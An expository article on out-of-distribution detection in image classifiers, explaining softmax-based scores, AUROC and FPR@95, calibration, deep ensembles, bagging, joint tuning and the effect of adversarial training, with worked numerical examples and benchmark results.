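# Ensembles of independently trained classifiers for out-of-distribution detection: what they gain and what they cost

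## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is detection measured?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a trained model receives an input unlike its training data. Researchers study it mostly in image classification, where a network learns a fixed list of classes and later receives photographs of things not on the list. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to one of the learned classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source and, in most tests, belongs to none of those classes. A system that recognises an OOD input can hand it to a person, switch to a safe state or decline to answer.

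One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. This usually gives a better warning signal than a single network does. The signals and the measures of their quality are much the same for one network as for several, and they are easiest to explain for one.

### Why the output is always a known class

A classifier with K classes ends in K real numbers called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

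pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence. The formula assigns no probability to "none of these". For example, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has ten classes of animals and vehicles. A network trained only on those classes still divides all of its probability among them when given a photograph of an apple.

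An even split of probability among the classes would be a clear warning, but it is uncommon. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten MNIST digits, its average confidence was 91%. A confidence score is therefore a poor guide on its own, but comparing scores is still useful, because a randomly chosen digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

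### New classes, and old classes that look different

An unfamiliar image may show a new kind of object (semantic shift) or a known kind of object under new conditions, such as blur or a change of artistic style (covariate shift). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark covering about 40 detection methods, reserves "OOD" for new classes, so a blurry dog is still in-distribution because "dog" is still the right answer. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes corrupted and restyled versions of known classes among the shifts that a detector should catch.

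Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data closely, and far-OOD inputs differ from it plainly. Zhang and colleagues use these test sets for the two most common training sets:

| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, both small photographs of other objects | MNIST and SVHN (digits), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
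| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | SSB-hard (980 other ImageNet categories), NINCO (64 hand-checked classes) | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O (varied photographs) |

For CIFAR-10, test sets are grouped into near-OOD and far-OOD by what their images show. CIFAR-100, a near-OOD set, comes from the same image collection as CIFAR-10, so a detector gets little help from lighting, resolution or style and has to respond to the objects. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for a grouping by content, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly by construction.

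The division into near-OOD and far-OOD datasets has also changed between versions of the benchmark. The first version, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), defined near-OOD as a change of class only and far-OOD as a change of class plus an obvious change of style. It put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group, but version 1.5 puts both in the far group. Near-OOD averages for ImageNet are therefore not comparable between the two versions.

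### Three scores from one network

A detector consists of a score S(x), which should be higher for OOD inputs, and a threshold λ. It flags the input x when S(x) ≥ λ. People who deploy a detector seldom know in advance what OOD inputs it will receive, so they usually set the threshold using ID data alone, at a level that lets most ID inputs through. A score is called post-hoc if it can be computed from an already trained classifier without retraining. Three post-hoc scores recur throughout the literature.

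- **Maximum softmax probability (MSP)** is the confidence itself, maxₖ pₖ. A low value suggests an OOD input, so the detector uses its negative as the score.
- **Predictive entropy** is H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln K when every class has the same share.
- **Energy** is E = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ). It skips the softmax and works on the logits directly, and higher values suggest an OOD input.

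Suppose a network with three classes outputs logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71. The probabilities are therefore 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the MSP is 0.844. The entropy is 0.524, a little under half of the maximum for three classes, ln 3 = 1.099. The energy is −ln 64.71 = −4.17.

Subtracting 3 from every logit gives 1, −1 and −2. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the MSP and the entropy, but the energy rises to −1.17. This is because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

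Liu and colleagues also argue that training itself lowers the energy of familiar data, but this claim seems too strong. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not the loss. The case for energy rests on measurements, which are good overall but uneven in places.

A spread-out prediction can have two causes, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The outcome of a coin flip is uncertain however much we know about the coin, and this is aleatoric uncertainty. Not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail is epistemic uncertainty, which a dictionary can resolve. For a classifier, a smudged digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, and an apple shown to a classifier of animals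 and vehicles is a case of epistemic uncertainty. This distinction is only a rough guide because, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, researchers use each term for several different mathematical quantities. One of these quantities is mutual information, which measures how much several networks disagree.

### AUROC and FPR@95

The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold changes. The area is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

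Suppose four ID images have OOD scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images have scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. There are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD images at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three ID images, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all four. The OOD image therefore scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it.

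AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. FPR@95 is the share of negatives that the detector wrongly counts as positive at the threshold where it catches 95% of the positives, so lower is better. Its meaning depends on which group is "positive", and papers differ on this. Zhang and colleagues define OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR@95 is the rate of false alarms on familiar images when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues, in the earlier version of the same benchmark, define ID inputs as positive, as do Liu and colleagues. Their FPR@95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

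For the seven images above, FPR@95 is 25% if OOD is the positive class and 67% if ID is. With so few images, reaching a 95% true positive rate means correctly identifying every positive image. If OOD is positive, the threshold must be 0.4 to catch all three OOD images, which also flags one of the four ID images. If ID is positive, the threshold must be just above 0.6 to accept all four ID images, which also accepts two of the three OOD images. The AUROC is 83% in both cases, since swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel showed. Anyone comparing FPR@95 across papers has to check which class each paper treats as positive.

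### What the numbers look like

Near-OOD detection with one ordinary network is mediocre. Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs, in percent:

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

Energy helps on far-OOD inputs but not on near-OOD ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar pattern when they compared all three scores on networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Averaged over nine OOD test sets, the AUROC was 84.5% for MSP, 86.0% for entropy and 88.6% for energy. On the test set closest to the training classes, energy had the lowest AUROC at 76.0%, compared with 77.6% for MSP and 78.2% for entropy.

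Those are medium-sized networks of an older design. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) show in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that larger networks with more pre-training do far better on the familiar benchmarks. They ran 21 post-hoc scores on EVA02-L, a strong recent image classifier, and kept the best result for each test set. This somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because nobody could choose a score after seeing the results in deployment. They treat ID as the positive class, so FPR@95 measures the share of OOD images mistaken for ID.

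| OOD test set for ImageNet-1K | FPR@95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 99.8 |
| NINCO | 16.9 | 96.7 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 94.1 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 92.7 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2 | 83.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | 84.2 |

Fi-ImageNet-1k, their own test set, consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that were mislabeled and show none of the thousand classes. The detector fails to flag almost two thirds of them. The last two rows also show why one measure is not enough. The detector's AUROC is slightly better on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-1K-OOD, but its FPR@95 is nearly 17 points worse.

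Some of the other rows use test sets that contain objects from ImageNet's thousand known classes. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets for ImageNet and found such objects in 2.5% of the iNaturalist images, 25.6% of Textures and 41.6% of SSB-hard. A good network recognises these objects with high confidence and is penalised for missing an OOD image. In one example, a photo of an empty desert road with a pole beside it, the weaker network scored better because it failed to recognise the pole, which the stronger one correctly identified. They checked each of the 5,879 images in their replacement test set, NINCO, by eye.

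The contamination makes low error rates on SSB-hard difficult to interpret. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images should accept about 40% of SSB-hard, because about that share contains known objects. The 33.1% in the table is lower, which suggests the detector is rejecting some images it should accept. NINCO results deserve more weight than SSB-hard results when a paper reports both.

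Detectors also do worse when images of the known classes vary in appearance. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and freshly collected images of these classes to the ID side of the ImageNet test, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far-OOD. Most other detection scores also lost more than ten points on near-OOD. A detector that does well on a benchmark may therefore be responding largely to how an image looks, in which case it would raise false alarms on blurry images of known classes.

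### Calibration

Papers on ensembles usually report calibration alongside detection, but it is a separate property. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and measures the gap between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error. This metric sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the difference between average confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. If one bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% are right, and another has 40 with an average confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

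Guo and colleagues found that the accurate networks of their day were badly overconfident. This finding does not extend to all newer networks. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer designs, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated.

A classifier can be well calibrated on ID test data and still detect OOD inputs poorly. For an image of an unknown object, every class is wrong, so any confidence is too high, and calibration error on ID images does not measure this. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP on ImageNet-1K from 76.0% to 77.1%.

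## How are several independent networks turned into one detector?

MSP and predictive entropy are each computed from one list of class probabilities. Several networks produce several lists, and the simplest way to build one detector from them is to average the lists and score the average. This is the core of the deep ensemble, which *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed as a way to measure uncertainty. Engineers had long averaged networks' predictions to raise accuracy, but it was not obvious that the averaged probabilities would also show when a prediction is unreliable.

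The leading alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. Bayesian networks are often slower to train and need substantial changes to the training procedure, while a deep ensemble consists of ordinary networks trained in nearly the usual way.

### The recipe

1. Choose a network that outputs class probabilities, and a training loss that is a proper scoring rule. The usual cross-entropy loss qualifies.
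2. Make M copies of the network and give each its own random starting weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set, shuffled separately, with no exchange of information between copies. An optional extra is adversarial training, which adds slightly altered copies of the training inputs.
4. Run all M networks on a new input x and average their probabilities with equal weights: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y|x).
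5. Compute an OOD score, such as predictive entropy, from the average.

Because the members never interact, M machines can train them at the same time.

Suppose three networks have learned the same three classes. On a familiar input, each gives about (0.96, 0.02, 0.02). The average is the same, with a top probability of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.196. On an unfamiliar input, the networks give these probabilities:

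| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.394 |
| Network B | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.518 |
| Network C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.802 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 1.085 |

A detector that flags inputs with confidence below 0.6 would miss this input if it used any one of the three networks alone. The ensemble's confidence is only 0.40, so the same threshold flags the input. The entropy of the average is close to 1.099, the maximum for three classes.

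Mutual information, the measure of disagreement, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Here it is 1.085 − 0.571 = 0.514. On the familiar input it is 0, because the networks agree. It would also be 0 if all three networks gave (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), even though the averaged prediction would be as uncertain as in the table.

The method fails when the members make the same mistake. If all three networks gave 0.90 to class 1, the average would also be 0.90, and the ensemble would be no more likely than a single network to flag the input as out-of-distribution.

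### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number S(p, y) to a predicted distribution p once the outcome y is known, with higher numbers for better predictions. If outcomes follow a true distribution q, the expected score is S(p, q) = Σᵧ q(y) S(p, y). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call the rule proper if predicting the true distribution gives a higher expected score than any other prediction, that is, if S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q) for all p and q, with equality only when p = q.

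Cross-entropy loss is −ln p(y), so minimising it means maximising the score ln p(y). The gap between the best possible expected score and the score of a prediction p is

S(q, q) − S(p, q) = −Σᵧ q(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

For any positive number t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Substituting t = p(y)/q(y) shows that the sum on the right is at most Σᵧ p(y) − Σᵧ q(y) = 1 − 1 = 0. The gap is therefore never negative and is zero only when p = q, a result known as Gibbs' inequality.

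For example, suppose that 70% of photographs with a certain blurry appearance show a cat and 30% show a dog. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 has an expected log score of −0.611. The score is worse at 0.5 (−0.693) and at 0.9 (−0.765). If the score were instead the probability given to the correct class, the expected score would be 0.58 for the accurate answer of 0.7, 0.66 for 0.9 and 0.70 for complete certainty, so training on this rule would make a network overconfident.

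The Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, is also proper if its sign is reversed so that higher is better.

Most classifiers already train with cross-entropy, so this step changes little for them. It matters more for regression, where networks usually learn to predict a single number by minimising squared error. A common shortcut was to train five such networks and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on a dataset of song release years, the intervals that should have held 80% of the true values held only 20%. Their own method, in which each network predicts a variance as well as a mean, was well calibrated on the same data. Disagreement between networks is therefore not a complete measure of uncertainty.

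The guarantee behind proper scoring rules is also limited because it concerns the average score over the true distribution, while a network trains on a finite sample in which most images have one label and no close duplicate. A large network can fit those labels with near certainty, so training with a proper scoring rule could have produced the overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues measured. OOD inputs do not enter the loss, so the rule does not directly constrain the probabilities on them. For those inputs, the recipe relies on the networks disagreeing.

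### Why every network sees all the data

Bagging is an older way to make ensemble members differ, and is popular for decision trees. Each member trains on a bootstrap sample, made by drawing N examples at random with replacement from a training set of N. Some examples appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which approaches 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 as N grows. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each member would see only about 31,600 different ones.

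Bagging is useful when models would otherwise be nearly identical. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different starting weights, and they typically need a lot of data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and shuffling the training data were enough for good performance.

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2015), in *Why M Heads are Better than One*, had already found the same for accuracy. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in starting weights, only in bootstrap sample, or in both. The CIFAR ensembles had four members and the ImageNet ones had five. The table gives accuracy in percent:

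| Dataset and network | One network | Random starts | Bagging | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 77.1 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Network in Network | 60.2 | 66.5 | 62.1 | 61.7 |
| ImageNet, CaffeNet | 56.8 | 59.9 | 57.5 | 57.4 |
| ImageNet, Network in Network | 58.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 60.5 |

The ensemble that used random starts alone did best in every row. In the last row, the bagged ensemble was less accurate than a single network trained on all the data.

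To find the cause, Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images and no duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so they attributed the drop to the missing images rather than the repeated ones. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports newer experiments in which bagged ensembles also did worse every time.

Missing data cannot fully explain why bootstrapping fails to help. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from bootstrapping over simpler baselines. Their result suggests that varying the data adds little useful variety to networks that already differ in their starting weights.

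Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much variety comes from the random seed and how much from the training data. They made 25 versions of the CIFAR-10 training set by giving the images different random weights, without dropping any image entirely. On each version they trained 25 networks that differed only in the seed, which sets things like the starting weights and the shuffling. They could then split the mutual information for each test input into a part due to the seed and a part due to the data.

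On CIFAR-10, the data part was on average about 11% as large as the seed part. It was 30% as large on ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles and 66% on a set of skin-lesion images. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on all the data, ranked inputs in nearly the same order as the seed part did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97.

These results support training every member on all the data, at least when data are plentiful. On the skin-lesion set, which had only 900 training images, an ordinary ensemble missed a substantial part of the uncertainty. But Jain and Bates measured where disagreement comes from, and did not test whether including the part due to the training data would improve OOD detection.

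### The original tests on unknown classes

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested whether their ensembles were more uncertain about classes absent from training. They mainly compared them with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less compute to train because it uses one network, run several times with random units switched off, and averages the outputs. Both methods used the same number of predictions, so an ensemble of five networks was compared with five dropout runs.

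In one test, small networks with three hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify the handwritten digits of MNIST and then received images of letters from NotMNIST, which are the same size. The ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both gave low entropy on digits, as they should. On letters, the ensemble's entropy rose much faster as M, the number of networks or dropout samples, increased. Monte Carlo dropout still gave some letters an entropy near zero, so it classified them as digits with high confidence.

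In another test, convolutional networks learned to classify colour photographs of house-number digits from SVHN and were then tested on photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Dropout again made overconfident predictions on the unknown classes, while the ensemble was more uncertain.

The ImageNet experiment used only the dog categories for training and the other categories as unknown classes. Larger ensembles gave more uncertain predictions for images that did not show dogs. This is probably the most demanding of the three designs, because the dogs and non-dogs come from the same collection of photographs.

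The weakness of all three tests is that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present the results as histograms of entropy for known and unknown classes, without an AUROC or an error rate at a threshold. How well a detector works depends on how much the two histograms overlap. Higher entropy on letters is useful only if entropy on digits does not rise with it. A reader can judge this by eye but cannot tell how many letters a detector would catch. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed AUROC for this task at about the same time, which gave later papers a common measure.

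A further experiment, closer to practical use, mixed test images of MNIST digits and NotMNIST letters, kept only the predictions above a chosen confidence, and measured how many were correct. Every prediction on a letter counted as wrong, so high confidence on letters lowered accuracy. Dropout's accuracy was low even at high confidence thresholds, while the ensemble's was much higher. These accuracies depend on the ratio of digits to letters, so this experiment doesn't give a general detection rate either.

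The ensembles also made the shared mistakes that averaging cannot fix. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a handwritten 1, and disagreed more on letters that look nothing like a digit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that the measure is meaningful, but it also means that a detector is most likely to miss the letters that look most like digits.

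### Tuning the members separately or together

Members could train together on the loss of their averaged prediction. When Lee and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 77.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.9% to 49.8% on ImageNet with CaffeNet. They attributed the drop to a lack of diversity among the members.

A milder option is to train the members separately but choose their settings by how well the ensemble performs. The usual practice is to find the best settings for one network and use them for all M. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) compared individual and joint tuning in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. Individual tuning picks the setting with the lowest average loss across members on held-out data, while joint tuning picks the one with the lowest loss for the averaged prediction.

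Tuning the networks individually and tuning them jointly can select different settings. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct class under setting A, and both assign it 0.55 under setting B. The members' average cross-entropy loss is 0.655 under A and 0.598 under B, so individual tuning selects B. The averaged probability is 0.6 under A and 0.55 under B, which gives the ensemble losses of 0.511 and 0.598, so joint tuning selects A. An ensemble's cross-entropy loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. Individual tuning ignores the difference between the two, which grows when the members make different errors.

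In their comparison, Fredsgaard and Schmidt used ensembles of four networks for images (CIFAR-10) and graphs (NCI1), and ensembles of eight for tables of forest data (Covertype) and news articles (AG News). They tuned the temperature, the stopping time and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

The clearest case against individual tuning is temperature scaling. Fitting a temperature to each member corrects that member's confidence, but averaging then lowers the confidence again wherever members disagree. The ensemble can end up underconfident even though every member is well calibrated. Joint scaling fits one temperature for all members so that the average comes out right. With 5% of the training data held out to fit the temperatures, the expected calibration errors of the ensembles were:

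| Task | No scaling | Each member separately | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| NCI1 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

On CIFAR-10, separate scaling improved the average single network from 0.012 to 0.009 but made the ensemble worse. Joint scaling was at least as good as separate scaling on all four tasks, although not scaling worked best on NCI1.

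Joint tuning helped most consistently with early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Stopping all members when the ensemble stopped improving, instead of stopping each at its own best point, gave the ensemble lower error and loss on every task, although the members trained for longer and generally became worse calibrated individually. This adds little overhead if the members train side by side, but they are then no longer fully independent, because their predictions have to be combined during training.

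Tuning weight decay jointly is harder to justify, because each candidate value requires training a new ensemble. On three tasks, the best value for the ensemble was somewhat lower than the best value for one network, and on AG News it was the same. Using the lower value cut the error on NCI1 from 19.2% to 18.5%. On CIFAR-10 it left the error about the same and reduced the calibration error from 0.009 to 0.006. On Covertype it reduced the error slightly but made calibration worse. Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest starting from the best value for one network and trying slightly lower ones.

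All these gains are in accuracy, loss and calibration on familiar data, and the study did not measure OOD detection. Joint early stopping increased disagreement among the members on AG News, reduced it on Covertype and left it about the same on the other two tasks, so there is no strong reason to expect it to make an ensemble a much better detector.

Joint tuning also conflicts with training every network on all the data, because the whole ensemble can only be tested fairly on examples that no member has trained on. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's error before any scaling was 4.08% with 1% of the training data held out, 4.26% with 5% and 4.65% with 20%. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also tried giving each member a different held-out set that overlaps with those of two other members, so that every example helps to train some of the networks and pairs of members can still be tested together. With 20%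 held out, this reduced the error to 4.51%, but a single shared set of 1% to 5% usually worked best for temperature scaling.

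## Does adversarial training improve the ensemble's uncertainty estimates?

Adversarial training is the optional step in the deep ensemble recipe. It trains each network on extra copies of its training images, altered slightly to raise the network's loss. It helped on handwritten digits. On photographs, the evidence is mixed for ensembles and mostly negative for single networks, so someone who wants to detect natural OOD inputs can usually leave it out.

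### The fast gradient sign step

Small, well-chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it even though a person sees no difference. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made their altered copies with the fast gradient sign method, a quick way of finding such changes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x, y))

Here ℓ is the loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓℓ has one entry per pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The recommended ε is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 for pixel values from 0 to 255. If the inputs have different ranges, as in a table of measurements, each one moves by 1% of its own range.

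Member m of the ensemble computes the gradient with its own current weights, then adjusts those weights to reduce the summed loss ℓ(θₘ, x, y) + ℓ(θₘ, x′, y), where the altered copy x′ keeps the original label y. The members still exchange no information, but each takes nearly twice as long to train.

For example, take a two-class classifier for images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose the logit of the correct class minus the other logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and every weight is +0.05 or −0.05. If the sum is 1 for an image, the correct class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731. The step darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the sum by 0.0005, for a total of 0.392. The probability drops to 0.647, and the summed loss is 0.313 + 0.435 = 0.748.

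Moving each pixel by 0.01 in a random direction would have far less effect than the gradient step, because most of the changes would cancel. The sum would typically change by 0.0005 × √784 = 0.014, which is 28 times smaller. With D pixels that all matter equally, the gradient step has about √D times the effect of a random one.

### What smoothing can and cannot do

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw adversarial training as a way to smooth a network's predictions with little computation, so that an image almost identical to a training image gets almost the same prediction. Training on altered copies raises the probability of the correct label in a small neighbourhood of each training image. Ideally, one would smooth in all 2ᴰ directions given by moving each of an image's D pixel values up or down, but for MNIST that is about 10²³⁶ directions. Adversarial training instead uses the gradient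 to choose one direction in which the loss is high.

This argument is reasonable for inputs close to the training data, but most OOD inputs are not close. Adversarial training changes each pixel of a digit by at most 1% of the pixel range, while a letter differs from any digit by almost the full range at many pixels, so the training loss includes no inputs as far from the digits as letters are.

A smooth function can give very confident predictions far from its training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on two groups of points, one around x = −1 and the other around x = 1, and gives the probability of the second group as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷˣ). At x = 1, reducing w from 4 to 2 makes the curve smoother and lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. At x = 10, where there are no training data, the confidence is above 0.99999 in both cases.

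Adversarial training also does not reward uncertainty on any input, because the altered copies of the training examples keep their original labels. Smoothing each member separately could either increase or reduce the disagreement that detection relies on, so experiments are needed to show whether adversarial training helps.

### The original ablation

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles of different sizes with and without adversarial training. To check that the gradient mattered, they also trained ensembles on copies of the training images altered in a random direction. They measured accuracy, log loss and Brier score on ordinary test images.

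"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" reports that adversarial training improved results on MNIST for every ensemble size and worked better than altering the inputs at random. It also helped with a shallower network and a convolutional one. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it helped slightly with one network and less as the ensemble grew. The paper suggests that adversarial training may hardly move the boundaries between well-separated classes, but leaves this open. Another possibility is that averaging the networks' predictions already corrects much of the overconfidence that adversarial training would have corrected.

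"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles" does not test adversarial training on ImageNet, where limited compute meant that only the number of networks was varied. On the paper's ten regression datasets, adversarial training brought no significant benefit. On one of them, which covers ship propulsion systems, it worsened a single network's log loss from −5.65 to −4.08 (lower is better).

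Most of these measurements concern familiar data. The evidence on unknown classes comes from MNIST networks tested on images of letters. As the ensemble grew, the peak of the entropy histogram moved toward higher entropy slightly faster with adversarial training than without it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues again gave no AUROC. They concluded that adversarial training helps on some datasets and measures and is "not strictly necessary in all cases".

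### Robustness and detection are different aims

Suppose a classifier knows cats but not apples. There are three things one might want from adversarial training:

- A photograph of a cat, altered to fool the classifier, should still get the label "cat".
- An ordinary photograph of an apple should get a high OOD score.
- A photograph of an apple, altered to look familiar to the detector, should still get a high OOD score.

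The fast gradient sign step directly trains the classifier only for altered images of familiar classes, such as an altered cat, and not for images of new classes. Researchers have sometimes blurred this distinction by treating every altered image as OOD. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that familiar images with small alterations should count as in-distribution, which fits the definition of OOD by class. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for flagging such images as OOD.

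A defence can make a classifier more accurate on altered images but worse at detecting out-of-distribution ones. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, tried randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. It raised a single network's accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images from 1.2% to 62.7%. However, it lowered the network's AUROC for detecting unaltered CIFAR-100 images from 86.3% to 62.9%, and for SVHN from 89.7% to 42.6%, which is worse than guessing.

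Randomised smoothing differs from adversarial training, and the conflict is not inevitable. Mitros and colleagues also tested MMLDA, a defence that presets a centre for each class in the network's feature space. It raised accuracy on altered images to 45.7% and the AUROC for CIFAR-100 to 99.9%. That AUROC is so far above the usual results for this pair of datasets that it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

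### Natural OOD inputs

Zhao and Cao (2022) ran the most direct later test with ensembles in *Dual Representation Learning for Out-of-distribution Detection*. They compared plain and adversarially trained ensembles of one to five ResNet-18 networks, training one set on CIFAR-10 and another on Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes of larger photographs. Measured by AUROC averaged over eight OOD test sets, adversarial training improved detection for the ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and worsened it for those trained on Mini-ImageNet.

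Ensembles with and without adversarial training probably differed only modestly, since with five networks both came close to the average AUROC of Zhao and Cao's own two-network method, which was 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.9% on Mini-ImageNet. A single plain network averaged 78.7% and 75.2%.

The test sets also make the CIFAR-10 result hard to interpret. Of the eight, one consists of birds, one of dogs, and one of cats and dogs, all of which are CIFAR-10 classes. A single network's AUROC on these three sets was only 61.5% to 68.0%. As with the contaminated ImageNet test sets, some of the improvement could come from recognising fewer familiar objects.

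Studies of single networks are less ambiguous. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, but different training. Several came from one adversarial training procedure, run with different limits on how much each image could be altered. The limit applies to the ℓ2 norm of the alteration, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Accuracy fell from 75.9% at a limit of 0 to 70.5% at a limit of 1, and AUROC fell from 88.9% to 86.0%.

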